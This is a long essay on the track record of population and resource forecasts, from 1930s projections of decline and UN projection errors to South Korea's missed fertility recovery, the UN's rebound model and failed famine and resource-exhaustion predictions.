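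In 1950 Frank Notestein, a leading American demographer, explained why he and his colleagues had expected birth rates to keep falling. The decline had started among the urban upper classes and was spreading to poorer and rural people, whose high rates were then falling fastest. Contraception was improving and becoming more common, and the middle-class standards that encouraged small families were spreading.

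All three are reasons to expect that groups with large families will come to resemble groups with small ones, and they did. John Simons's *The Development of Population Policy in Britain* (1973) cites the demographer David Glass, who observed that by the 1960s almost all married women in Britain had used birth control or meant to, and that family sizes had become fairly uniform. But the three reasons give no basis for predicting how many children the small-family groups would go on wanting. Couples who could control their births chose to have more children than their parents had, so Notestein's colleagues were right about the trend but wrong about the level.

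Why couples wanted more children is still disputed. Works in Progress stresses that parenthood became less burdensome, as household machines saved work, housing became easier to get, and childbirth became far safer. American maternal deaths fell 94 percent between 1936 and 1956, and one comparison of American states attributes 58 percent of the rise in fertility to that medical progress. The economist Richard Easterlin argued instead that people who grew up in the Depression had larger families because they were better off than they had expected. In 1978 he used this theory to predict another baby boom in the mid-1980s, but American fertility rose only from 1.83 births per woman in 1980 to 2.07 in 1990, and in Europe it mostly stayed flat or fell.

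### The opposite mistake

Once forecasters accepted the baby boom, they extended that into the future too. From 1956 the British government published yearly projections of the United Kingdom's population, which the statistician Gavin Ross collected in *The Great Population Scare*. The projection for the year 2000 rose and fell with the number of babies born in the year or so before it was made.

| Year of projection | Births in that year | Population projected for 2000 (millions) |
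|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 825,000 | 52.5 |
| 1960 | 918,000 | 60.3 |
| 1965 | 998,000 | 74.7 |
| 1970 | 904,000 | 66.1 |
| 1975 | 698,000 | 59.6 |

The actual population in 2000 was 59.6 million, so the 1965 projection was 15 million too high. Like the 1937 figure of 4.4 million, it was wrong because it extended a trend in births into the future. Births were around a million a year at the time, and the statisticians assumed they would keep rising, to 1,527,000 in 2000. The actual number that year was 679,000.

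Births began to fall in 1965, the year of the highest projection, and were down to 657,000 by 1977. Ross reasonably asks whether demographers in 1960 could have known about the coming changes in access to family planning and abortion. Parliament passed acts on both in 1967.

Ross describes the forecasts as fairly accurate by 1975, and that year's projection got the total population right, but its assumptions were wrong. The statisticians expected births to recover to 972,000 in 1989, when the actual number was 777,000, and they expected more people to leave the country than to arrive. Since there were far fewer births than they had assumed, lower mortality or higher migration must have made up the difference. The errors cancelled, so the accurate total is a weak reason to trust the method next time.

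By the late 1960s the public alarm had reversed. Simons reports that 326 members of parliament signed a motion in 1968 asking for machinery to warn them of the difficulties of population growth, thirty-one years after the Commons had debated the dangers of decline. In 1966 the president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had suggested a stable population of 40 million, about the number that England and Wales alone had in the 1930s, when people feared there would soon be too few. The earlier forecasts also misled planners, who moved people and industry out of London after the war on the assumption that there would be very little growth.

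Demographic theory also changed with the birth rate. Before the war, Landry and others described a demographic revolution with no fixed end. Van Bavel shows that the idea of a demographic transition, which ends in a balance of low birth and death rates, became dominant during the baby boom, when fertility happened to be high enough to make such a balance plausible. By the 1960s many demographers thought the transition was nearly complete, but fertility then fell below the replacement level without stabilizing there.

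### Wrong, or only early?

Van Bavel thinks the interwar demographers deserve more credit than they get. He found practically no relationship between unemployment and reproduction in eleven countries in the early 1930s, which counts against the usual explanation that low fertility was a response to the Depression. Fertility had also fallen through the prosperous 1920s. Demographers at the time attributed low fertility to individualism, the decline of religion, consumer spending, better contraception and women's ambitions outside the home, much the same causes researchers give today. Van Bavel calls the baby boom a fairly small and temporary interruption of a long decline, and suggests the interwar years were partly a "dress rehearsal" for the present.

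Lifetime figures support him. Low annual rates in 1930 might have meant only that couples were postponing births, but women born around 1900 finished their childbearing well short of replacement. Their net reproduction rate was 0.72 in England and Wales, 0.71 in Sweden and 0.69 in Germany. Of eleven countries Van Bavel lists, only the Netherlands reached 1. No generation of Italian women born between 1900 and 1951 replaced itself.

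Much of what they believed has come true. *The costs of a declining population* (2020), in the Financial Times, says Keynes was worrying "a couple of generations too soon". But being early is a much better defence of some of these claims than of others. Landry gave no date for his claim that once couples choose the size of their families, nothing guarantees a return to replacement, and the half-century since the 1970s has supported it. The projection for England and Wales did give dates, and it was wrong at every one after the first, by a factor of seven in 2020. If the country had closed schools and stopped building houses in 1937 to prepare for 17.7 million people in 2000, the later fall in fertility would not have made those decisions right.

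A forecast that predicts decline too early also gets later population sizes wrong. The thirty or so years of higher fertility produced large generations who then had children of their own. Even if birth rates had afterwards returned to exactly the path Charles projected, the population would have been far larger than her figures at every later date.

This episode also bears on the claim that lifetime births do not recover once they have fallen low, for which the evidence comes from women born from 1935 onwards. Lifetime births were well below replacement among British women born around 1900 but above it among those born in the mid-1930s. A large country thus recovered within about 35 years, which experts of the day had thought very unlikely. But this was a single recovery, shared by a group of connected countries, and it started after annual rates had been below replacement for ten or twenty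 years. In England and Wales, annual rates have now been below replacement for more than fifty years. Some of the likely causes of the boom also can't recur on the same scale, since childbirth in rich countries is already safe.

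## How accurate have official population projections been?

The 1937 calculation for England and Wales is a famous failure, but one case can't show how accurate projections usually are. The UN has published 28 editions of its world projections since 1951, and the early ones are old enough to compare with what happened. They did well on the size of the world's population three or four decades ahead and worse on individual countries. Recent projections have done badly on birth rates in countries where fertility was already low, and forecasts of decline depend most on those rates.

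### The world total

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. By 1998 its demographers put the figure for 2000 at 6.06 billion, which made the old projection 220 million, or 3.6 percent, too high. This calculation comes from the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by a panel of American experts. The panel found that UN projections for 2000 made from 1958 onwards were all too high, by 2.8 percent on average and by 7 percent in the worst case, the 1968 projection.

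Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) extended the comparison to 2020. Most projections since 1968 came within 1 or 2 percent of the latest estimates and none missed by more than 5 percent. (That is hard to square with the panel's 7 percent for the 1968 projection, though the UN also revises its estimates of past populations.)

The projections have been this accurate partly because populations turn over slowly. The panel cites a World Bank projection that about half the people then alive would still be living in 2050. Errors also cancel when demographers add up countries. If they project 10 percent too many people in one country and 10 percent too few in another of the same size, their total is right.

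Errors can cancel within a single projection too. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared the birth and death rates in UN projections with later estimates for 1950 to 1990. The 1958 projection overestimated the world's birth rate by an average of 5.5 births per 1,000 people a year and its death rate by 7 deaths per 1,000. Because population growth is births minus deaths, most of the error cancelled out. If the UN had been right about deaths and equally wrong about births, it would have projected about a quarter too many people after forty years. The 3.6 percent figure therefore understates how wrong the 1958 projection was about both births and deaths.

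### Single countries

The populations of individual countries are harder to project than the world's. The National Research Council's panel examined ten sets of UN and World Bank projections made between 1974 and 1992 and averaged the size of the errors across countries, whether the projections were too high or too low. The average error was 4.8 percent five years ahead and 17 percent thirty years ahead. The table's figures for 10 and 20 years follow from the panel's finding that the error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for every additional five years.

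| Horizon | Mean error in a country's population | Median error | Share of error due to a wrong starting population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 2% | at least 60% |
| 10 years | about 7% | 4% | about 40% |
| 20 years | about 12% | 8% | about 20% |
| 30 years | 17% | 12% | about 10% |

With an error of 17 percent, a country that demographers expected to have 50 million people could have 43 million or 60 million. The mean error is well above the median because a few projections had very large errors, some of more than 50 percent.

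Over short horizons, projections go wrong mainly because demographers don't know exactly how many people a country has to begin with. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than demographers had expected. Over longer horizons, wrong assumptions about births, deaths and migration become the main source of error. The panel found that errors in fertility contributed three to four times as much to errors in population as errors in mortality did. Migration mattered at least as much as fertility, and demographers predicted its direction correctly in only 60 percent of cases.

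World projections are also more accurate than country projections because migration doesn't change the world total. An unexpected move from Mexico to the United States, for example, makes the projections for both countries wrong but not the projection for the world. Projections also tend to be more accurate for larger populations. Over 20 years, the average error was 19 percent for countries with under a million people and 4 percent for those with 100 million or more, which hold about 60 percent of the world's population.

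Keilman found that population projections became clearly more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s, partly because the starting data improved. But when the National Research Council's panel compared projections of the same length, it found only weak evidence of progress after 1970. Most of the apparent improvement since then came from comparing recent projections, which had been tested over only a few years, with older ones tested over decades.

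If the average error kept growing by 2.5 percentage points every five years, it would reach about 40 percent after 75 years. That is an extrapolation too, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

 

But there is no record of UN projections at that distance to use instead, since the oldest of them is only now reaching 75.

### Too many children and too few old people

The largest errors were for the youngest and oldest people. In UN projections for Europe and Northern America made between 1965 and 1990, the projected number of children under five was 12 percent too high after 15 years, and the projected number of people aged 80 and over was 12 percent too low. Errors for people of roughly working age were mostly within 2 percent.

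Keilman attributes the projections' excess of children to sharp falls in birth rates that began around 1965, and their shortage of old people to pessimism about death rates, especially women's. The two errors were unrelated, but both made the projected population younger than the actual one. Anyone who used these projections to plan pensions would have underestimated the burden. On this evidence, official projections have underestimated ageing in rich countries.

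The errors in projected fertility itself look small. The National Research Council's panel found that projected fertility in industrial countries was too high by 1.5 percent on average after 5 years and by 4.5 percent after 20. At a rate of 1.7 children per woman, 4.5 percent is less than 0.08 of a child. These averages were reassuring in 2000, but they did not indicate how far fertility would fall in some countries over the next two decades.

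### Can better methods beat today's birth rates?

More sophisticated methods might avoid such errors. In *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018) tested 20 methods in 162 variants on 1,096 birth cohorts from 29 countries in the Human Fertility Database. They judged each method by how well it predicted the number of children women would have over their lives, and used the freeze-rate forecast as the benchmark.

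Only four methods consistently beat it. Two are simple extrapolations, and two are elaborate Bayesian models that combine a country's own record with the experience of many others. The Bayesian models were not consistently better than the extrapolations. Repeating the test with UN data for 201 countries gave much the same results.

The choice of method still matters. In the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Forecasting Fertility* (2018), an interview about the study, Bohk-Ewald said that some of the best methods were up to 40 percent more accurate than assuming that fertility rates would stay constant. But even they did poorly on eastern Germany, where fertility collapsed after reunification in 1990. She said that predicting such breaks was perhaps "the holy grail of all forecasting". Of the eight methods that also gave a range of likely outcomes, six gave ranges that were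 too narrow.

The study covers forecasts of how many children women already of childbearing age will end up having. This is much easier than forecasting births over a century, so the study doesn't support holding birth rates constant for that long. Suppose that women aged 30 have had 0.9 children each on average, and that today's rates for older ages add up to another 0.8. Holding those rates constant gives a forecast of 1.7. If the rates at older ages turn out 10 percent lower, the women will end up with 1.62 children. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high because the women had already had more than half of their children.

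Nothing is yet known about the childbearing of women who will be born in 2070. If a forecaster's birth rates for them are 10 percent too high, the forecast of their family size will be too high by the full 10 percent. The next generation will then have fewer mothers than forecast, which carries the error forward. The study can't show how large such errors tend to be, because it looks no further ahead than one woman's reproductive life. Even over that short period, it finds that most methods demographers have tried don't reliably forecast better than assuming today's rates will continue.

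### The recovery that did not come in South Korea

Statistics Korea, the national statistics office, published projections starting from 2010, when the country's total fertility rate was about 1.2. Its medium variant, which it treated as most likely, projected a rate of 1.37 in 2022, while its low variant projected a fall to 1.00. Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* compares both with what happened.

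| South Korea in 2022 | Medium variant | Low variant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Births | 450,000 | 320,000 | 246,000 |
| People aged 65 and over | 17.2% | 17.1% | 17.4% |

After about a dozen years, the medium projection of the fertility rate was 76 percent too high. In the older record, the normal error for industrial countries was 4.5 percent over 20 years. Actual fertility was also far below the low variant, which was meant to represent bad luck. A later projection was not much better. Starting from 2015, the office cut its medium figure for births in 2022 to 411,000 but raised its low figure to 351,000, and actual births were 30 percent below the low figure.

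A forecast made in 2010 that held the fertility rate constant would have been more accurate than the official medium variant, but it would still have put the 2022 rate at about 1.2, more than 50% above the actual figure.

Births fell 45 percent short of the projections, but this changed the share of old people by only a fraction of a point (last row of the table), because everyone over 65 in 2022 was already over 50 when the projections began. The shortfall will matter a great deal from the 2040s, when the missing children would have been working and having children of their own.

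The UN's demographers have repeatedly projected recoveries in fertility that did not come when expected. *Whiff after Whiff* (Resilience, 2024), by the physicist Tom Murphy, compares successive editions of the UN's projections with later fertility rates. In its 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 editions, the UN projected that South Korea's fertility would start rising almost at once. In the 2019 edition, it allowed for a little more decline before the rise, but the rate fell below that path too. Finland's rate fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019, while the UN projected a recovery in edition after edition.

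Murphy picked most of these countries because their fertility had fallen steeply, so the sample was bound to make the UN's projections look bad. But he included the three most populous countries for other reasons. In China and the United States, the recoveries the UN expected did not happen. In India, where fertility fell smoothly, the UN kept expecting the fall to slow sooner than it did.

The UN still projects a recovery in South Korea's fertility rate, from a low of about 0.7 births per woman to 1 by mid-century and 1.3 by 2100, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026). Births have risen recently, from a very low base. Even with the projected recovery, the population would fall from 52 million to 22 million by the end of the century. Statistics Korea now projects that the fertility rate will reach 1.08 by 2072.

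Future births depend heavily on whether the projected rise in fertility happens. Ignoring migration, births after three generations would be about 24 percent of their starting number if fertility stayed at 1.3 children per woman, and under 5 percent if it stayed at 0.75.

These failures are evidence against expecting low fertility to recover on its own soon. Forecasters in the 1930s missed a rise in fertility because they assumed its decline would continue, whereas those in the 2010s made the opposite mistake, expecting a recovery when fertility instead fell. But a recovery that did not come in twelve years could still come in fifty. The later forecasters also had no particular reason to expect one in South Korea, because they were relying on what had happened, on average, in other countries.

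### How the UN's model produces a rebound

The UN Population Division's *Methodology of the United Nations population estimates and projections* (2024) describes where the expected recoveries come from. The demographers divide each country's fertility history into phases. A country leaves the phase of decline only after its rate has dropped below 2 and its five-year average has then risen twice in a row. After that, the rate follows a different rule, which in outline is:

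next year's rate = long-run level + *r* × (this year's rate − long-run level) + random shock

The number *r* is less than 1, so part of the gap between the current rate and the long-run level closes each year. For example, take a country with a rate of 1.2 and a long-run level of 1.6, and suppose that *r* is 0.97. The gap halves in about 23 years, and after 76 years the average rate is 1.56. (These values are illustrative. The demographers estimate them separately for each country.)

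Because the random shocks average out to zero, the average path must rise for any country in this phase whose fertility is below its long-run level, whatever is happening to housing, work or marriage there. For a country like South Korea, which has not yet had its two rises in fertility, every simulated path keeps falling for a time but eventually turns upward.

That puts a lot of weight on the long-run fertility level, which the demographers estimate only from the 39 countries and areas that have already met the test for a recovery. South Korea, Thailand, Greece and Canada have not, so they are left out of the estimate, which may be too high as a result.

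The bias is smaller than it sounds, because a country stays in the group even if its fertility falls again. The group includes Finland, Japan, Italy and China, whose later declines help to explain why its average long-run fertility level is as low as 1.62.

The demographers simulate 2,000 paths for each country and use the mean as their central projection. The 80 percent range leaves out the highest and lowest tenth of the paths in each year, and the 95 percent range leaves out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent. For the 39 countries, the 95 percent range for average fertility in 2100 runs from 1.33 to 1.85, well below replacement level.

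The UN Population Division also gives a probability of 0.1 percent that fertility will return to 2.1 within 30 years in 24 countries where it is now below 1.4 and the population has already peaked. I would not treat this figure as precise, because the data behind the model begin in 1950, after fertility in Britain, France and the United States had already recovered from its interwar low. The model's estimate of how likely recoveries are therefore leaves out the most striking one on record.

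So the model is probably biased towards small recoveries because of how it selects countries, and against large ones because of when its data start. Its ranges assume that the future will vary about as much as the period since 1950 did. The demographers acknowledge an "implicit assumption that the conditions facilitating fertility decline will persist". Such ranges can also shift quickly. The UN's estimated chance of a population peak this century jumped within a decade, partly because fertility fell further than expected in China and somewhat faster than expected in parts of Africa.

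### Why the main institutions disagree

Two other institutions publish long-range projections for the whole world: the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which works with IIASA, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which leads the Global Burden of Disease Study. The table gives the central projection from each institution. The figures for these two come from *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*, a summary by the campaign group Population Matters.

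| Institution | Peak population | Population in 2100 | Main basis for projecting fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2024) | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion | Past patterns of decline and recovery |
| Wittgenstein Centre (2023) | 10.1 billion, 2080 | 9.9 billion | Education and expert judgement |
| IHME (2020) | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion | Women's education and access to contraception |

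All three use cohort-component projection, so they disagree because they put different rates into it. Part of the disagreement is due to when the projections were made. When IHME published its projection in 2020, the UN's figure for 2100 was 10.9 billion, 2.1 billion higher than IHME's. The UN has since lowered its figure by 0.7 billion, which closes a third of the gap.

The Wittgenstein Centre divides each country's population by education as well as by age and sex. This can lower projected fertility even if fertility within each education group stays the same. For example, if women with secondary schooling have 2.5 children on average and other women have 5.5, raising the share with secondary schooling from 40 to 80 percent lowers average fertility from 4.3 to 3.1. Forecasters can predict part of this shift because girls who are at school today will be mothers in the 2040s.

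Lutz, Butz and colleagues (2014), who helped to produce the Centre's projections, criticised the UN for using 60 years of national statistics to extrapolate 90 years ahead, with no room for expert knowledge of particular countries. The Centre had consulted several hundred experts instead. The criticism is fair, but expert judgement has also been wrong, as when experts in 1950 expected the baby boom to fade quickly. The Centre's earlier projections also assumed a recovery, with fertility in low-fertility countries converging on 1.75 children per woman by 2200.

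IHME's researchers predict fertility from women's education and access to contraception. Medical Xpress (2020) points out that this requires predicting education and contraception too. If a government unexpectedly stops building schools, the fertility forecast will also be wrong. The UN's demographers agree that faster progress on both would make fertility fall faster than in their central projection, but they don't try to forecast that progress.

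By contrast, O'Sullivan (2023) argues that history gives little support to the idea that education, rising incomes or city life drive fertility down, and that most projections have underestimated world population growth. The second claim does not fit the UN's projections for 2000, which were all too high. The UN Population Division reports that fertility has recently fallen more slowly than expected in Pakistan, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but faster than expected in Nigeria and Kenya.

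In a PRB comparison, IHME and IIASA projected that average fertility would drop below replacement in the 2050s, while the UN, in its 2019 edition, projected this only for the 2080s. The projections differed even more for countries where fertility is very high. The date at which world population starts to fall therefore depends less on whether fertility recovers in South Korea or Italy than on how quickly it falls in countries where women still have four or five children.

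## Why did forecasts of famine and resource exhaustion fail?

People who distrust century-long forecasts of depopulation often point to older forecasts that extended growth instead of decline and failed. Between 1798 and 1972, several famous authors calculated that population or industry would outgrow the supply of food, coal or metals. The world now feeds eight times as many people as in 1798, and Britain stopped burning coal for electricity with billions of tonnes still in the ground. How much these failures count against a forecast of population decline depends on why they happened.

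### Malthus and the two ratios

The English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that unchecked population grows by multiplication, while the food supply grows only by addition. In his illustration, population doubles every 25 years (1, 2, 4, 8), while food rises by the same fixed amount (1, 2, 3, 4). After 225 years, there are 512 times as many people and ten times as much food.

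Those 225 years ended in 2023. World population had grown about eightfold, from roughly one billion, and the average person ate better than in 1798, so food production must have grown more than eightfold. Malthus's tenfold allowance for food, which he thought generous, was therefore not wildly wrong, but the multiple he calculated for population was more than 60 times the actual one.

Malthus used his two ratios to show that something must always be holding population down, such as hunger, disease or late marriage, and he thought these checks were already at work. He never expected population to grow 512-fold, and his essay gives no date for a catastrophe. He did not foresee that couples would choose to have fewer children as they became richer and better fed.

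### Jevons and British coal

When the economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, Britain led the world in industry, and its industry ran on coal. Jevons warned that cheap coal could not last. He expected mines to get deeper and coal to get more expensive until British manufacturers could no longer compete, long before the coal ran out.

According to official statistics, British coal output had grown by a little over 3.5 percent a year since 1854. Jevons extended that rate from the 83.6 million tons of 1861 and got 467 million tons for 1911 and 2,607 million for 1961. At that rate, total use from 1861 to 1970 would be about 103 billion tons. The best geological estimate was that Britain had 83 billion tons of coal down to 4,000 feet, 1,500 feet deeper than any mine then in use.

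He said he did not expect this to happen. He correctly concluded that growth at 3.5 percent could not continue and that Britain would feel the slowdown within a century. Growth in coal output had slowed to about 2.2 percent a year by the 1890s, and output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data. In 1961 it was roughly 190 million tonnes, about 7 percent of the figure obtained by extending the 3.5 percent growth rate.

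Jevons wrongly predicted that once growth stopped, Britain would either sink into poverty or lose its young people to emigration every year, because he had considered three ways to replace cheap British coal and thought none would work.

The first was importing coal. Jevons calculated that replacing Britain's supply from America would take about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the largest vessel of the day, and dismissed the idea as a commercial absurdity. In 2025 Britain imported 1.65 million tonnes, nearly 14 times what it mined, and a third came from Colombia, according to the UK government's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026).

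Jevons also had a good objection to relying on more efficient use of coal. Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron from seven tons to about two. But cheaper iron attracted so many new buyers that output rose 31-fold between 1830 and 1863, and the coal burned to make it rose almost ninefold. Economists still call this the Jevons paradox. It applies when better technology makes a fuel cheaper to use, and much less when people save fuel because its price has gone up.

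The last possibility was a substitute for coal, and Jevons thought none as good was likely to appear. According to Resilience's *Jevons' coal question*, he failed to foresee greater efficiency under high energy prices and the large-scale arrival of petroleum. Gas, nuclear power and wind followed. Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024, and coal met 0.8 percent of the country's energy demand in 2025.

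British mines produced only 120,000 tonnes of coal that year. There is almost no demand for the coal that is left, although the official estimate of what is still worth mining in Great Britain is about 3.8 billion tonnes, enough to last more than 30,000 years at that rate.

### The famines of the 1970s

By the mid-1960s world population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than ever before. India had two failed monsoons in a row and depended on American grain. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They extrapolated the rapid growth in population and the slow growth in harvests, and concluded that mass famine would arrive by about 1975. They proposed that the United States stop sending food to countries they thought it could not save, including India and Egypt.

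Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, reached many more readers with *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. His claim was much firmer than those of Malthus and Jevons because it gave a date and ruled out any effective response.

Famine did kill people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but probably only a few million. Ehrlich's best defence is to count everyone who died of illnesses that hunger had made worse, which one 1972 estimate put at 10 to 20 million people a year, or 100 to 200 million over ten years. But by that count, people were already dying at this rate when he wrote. He had forecast a sudden worsening, and the world's death rate instead fell during the decade.

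New varieties of wheat explain much of the difference in India. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heavy heads topple the stalks and ruin the crop. In Mexico, a team under the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheat with a short Japanese type, whose stiff stalks could carry the extra grain. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, an increase of about two thirds, while its population grew by roughly an eighth. Similar varieties of rice spread through Asia in the same years. The spread of these crops became known as the Green Revolution.

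The change was under way while the Paddocks and Ehrlich were writing, but it barely showed in the harvest statistics. Markets alone did not produce it. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for wheat research in Mexico since the 1940s, and the Indian government bought the seed, guaranteed farmers a price and promoted fertiliser. Fear of famine gave officials a reason to act, so the alarm may have helped to prevent the predicted famines, although the breeding work began twenty years before Ehrlich's book.

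The forecast also served as an argument for coercion. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) criticises a leading scientific journal's tribute to Ehrlich for omitting that he wanted the United States to back forced sterilisation of Indian men who had several children. Such measures can look merciful to someone who believes that hundreds of millions will otherwise starve.

### What *The Limits to Growth* claimed

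The most ambitious of these works was *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), written by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an association of businesspeople, scientists and officials. It used a computer model of the world, later known as World3, in which population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affected one another.

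In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Meadows and colleagues concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden decline in population and industry. They added that people could change these trends and live comfortably in a stable world. The book did not predict that the world would run out of oil or metals by 2000, although many later writers say it did.

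The best known of the book's scenarios, the "standard run", assumes no great change in how people behave. In it, industry uses up the easily reached resources and has to put more and more of its capital into mining, until it can no longer replace worn-out factories. Industry, farming and health care collapse, and the death rate rises. When the researchers doubled the assumed resources, growth went on a little longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. They called their graphs "not exact predictions" and put little weight on the timing. But they also wrote that without major change growth would "certainly stop within the next century", which is a conditional forecast.

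Meadows and colleagues argued that anyone who rejects a long extrapolation as absurd is assuming that something in the system will change, and should therefore specify what, by how much and when. As an example, they extended the growth rates of the 1960s to 2000 and got an average income of $23,200 in Japan and $100 in China, in 1968 dollars, figures they did not believe themselves.

It is fair to ask someone who offers a rival forecast to name what will change, but a critic can reasonably expect a change without being able to name it. In 1865 nobody could have described a nuclear reactor, yet a reader who doubted that British industry would collapse when its coal ran out would have been right.

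Part of the book's argument used simpler arithmetic than the model. The researchers estimated that at most 3.2 billion hectares could ever be farmed and that each person needed an average of 0.4 hectares. The 7 billion people they expected around 2000 would need 2.8 billion hectares, and houses and roads would take up more land. They concluded that a desperate shortage would come before 2000 if land needs per person and population growth stayed as they were. Today farmers feed more than 8 billion people from about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or roughly 0.2 hectares each. At 0.4 hectares each, feeding them would take more land than the researchers thought could ever be farmed.

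### How long will reserves last?

The book's most quoted numbers are its estimates of how long each mineral would last. The usual measure divides known reserves by one year's use, so a country that has 100 million tonnes and uses one million a year has enough for 100 years. This assumes that use stays constant, but in 1970 the use of every mineral on the list was growing.

Let *s* be the number of years that reserves would last at constant use, and let use grow at a rate *g* each year. Total use over *t* years, measured in years of today's use, is then (e^(*gt*) − 1) ÷ *g*. The reserves run out when this total equals *s*, which gives

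*t* = ln(1 + *gs*) ÷ *g*

With 100 years of reserves and growth of 3 percent, *gs* is 3 and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. Dividing by 0.03 gives 46 years, less than half as long as the reserves would last without growth. The table shows some of the book's results, counted from 1970.

| Metal | Years at constant use | Yearly growth in use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
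|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 17 | 1.1% | 15 | 61 |
| Lead | 26 | 2.0% | 21 | 64 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

The researchers used the last column to answer anyone who hoped for new discoveries. Five times as much chromium would last only 1.6 times as long. If use grows at 2.6 percent a year, each doubling of a large reserve adds only about 27 years. This is the strongest part of their case, and the mathematics is correct.

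But the formula depends just as heavily on the growth rate. If use falls by 1 percent a year, 100 years of reserves never run out, because all future use adds up to exactly 100 years' worth at today's rate. So with a modest change in the trend, from 3 percent growth to a 1 percent decline, reserves that would have run out in 46 years last indefinitely.

The other weakness is the word "reserves". Geologists use it for deposits that companies have already found and can mine at a profit with present prices and technology, not for everything in the ground. Exploration costs money, so a mining company has little reason to prove deposits that it won't touch for fifty years. Reserves are therefore a working inventory that companies replenish, much as a shop with four days' supply of milk orders more before it runs out.

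For example, the 1972 table lists copper reserves of 308 million tons, enough to last until about 1991 if use kept growing, or until 2018 if reserves were five times as large. Miners have since dug up more than 600 million tonnes, about twice the reserves in the table. The US Geological Survey estimated that about 980 million tonnes of reserves remained in 2024, when 23 million tonnes were mined. Those reserves would last about 43 years at constant use, compared with 36 years for the reserves in 1970.

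Extraction since 1970 plus today's remaining reserves comes to more than five times the 1970 reserves, so the book's fivefold allowance has so far proved a little too small. Even this larger supply would be gone if use had kept growing at 4.6 percent a year, which would have brought it to about 100 million tons a year by now. Mine output actually grew by roughly 2.5 percent a year. Exhaustion receded because supply grew and because demand grew much more slowly than the trend.

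### How people adjust to scarcity

Economists usually explain such outcomes by corrective feedback through prices. The steps overlap in practice, but they run roughly like this:

1. Use grows faster than supply, and the price rises.
2. Buyers waste less and recycle more.
3. Some buyers switch to another material that does the same job.
4. Producers look for new deposits, and poorer deposits that were not worth working become profitable.
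5. Inventors and firms have more to gain from a cheaper method or a replacement, and if they succeed, the price may fall again.

Power companies replaced copper with aluminium in overhead lines, telephone companies replaced it with glass fibre, and builders used plastic pipes instead. Mining firms learned to process ore with well under one percent copper, which earlier miners would have left as waste.

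Jevons described a much older example in the same book in which he doubted that anything could replace coal. English ironmasters once smelted iron with charcoal. As woodland near the furnaces disappeared, the price of firewood rose from five or six shillings a cord to twelve or fourteen. Some ironmasters moved to Ireland and used up the woods there within a few years. By 1740 England made only about 17,000 tons of iron a year and imported perhaps four fifths of what it used, mostly from Sweden and Russia.

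Inventors had meanwhile been trying to smelt iron with coal. The first patented a method in about 1612, and Dud Dudley succeeded on a small scale in 1621, but his business failed and others dropped the method. Abraham Darby opened his works at Coalbrookdale in 1709 and gradually replaced charcoal with coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities. The method spread after the middle of the century. English iron output reached 68,000 tons in 1788 and 4.8 million in 1864.

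The adjustment eventually worked very well, but it took about 150 years from the first patent, and English iron production shrank for much of that time. Imports filled the gap, but the world as a whole has nowhere to import from. Higher prices make a response likely, but they don't determine how long it will take or how much people will lose in the meantime. They also work only if someone has to pay them, and nobody pays for depleting a fishery or an atmosphere that no one owns.

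### The wager over five metals

The economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged his opponents to bet against him on any raw material and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted in 1980 and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

In their bet with Simon, Ehrlich's side bought, on paper, $200 worth of each of five metals at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet the real price of all five metals fell. The bundle lost almost 58 percent of its value, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for the difference of $576.07.

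Simon's supporters have treated this result as proof that resources don't become scarce. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested that claim by applying the bet to every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59.5 percent. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for Ehrlich, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 would have been his best.

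These 99 bets overlap so much that they cover only about ten separate decades. A period that starts in 1950, for example, shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951. Kiel and colleagues cite earlier work by McClintick and Emmett, who used separate decades and found that Simon would have won five out of ten by large margins, as well as a single bet over the whole century. The period to 2008 also ends near the top of a boom driven by Chinese demand.

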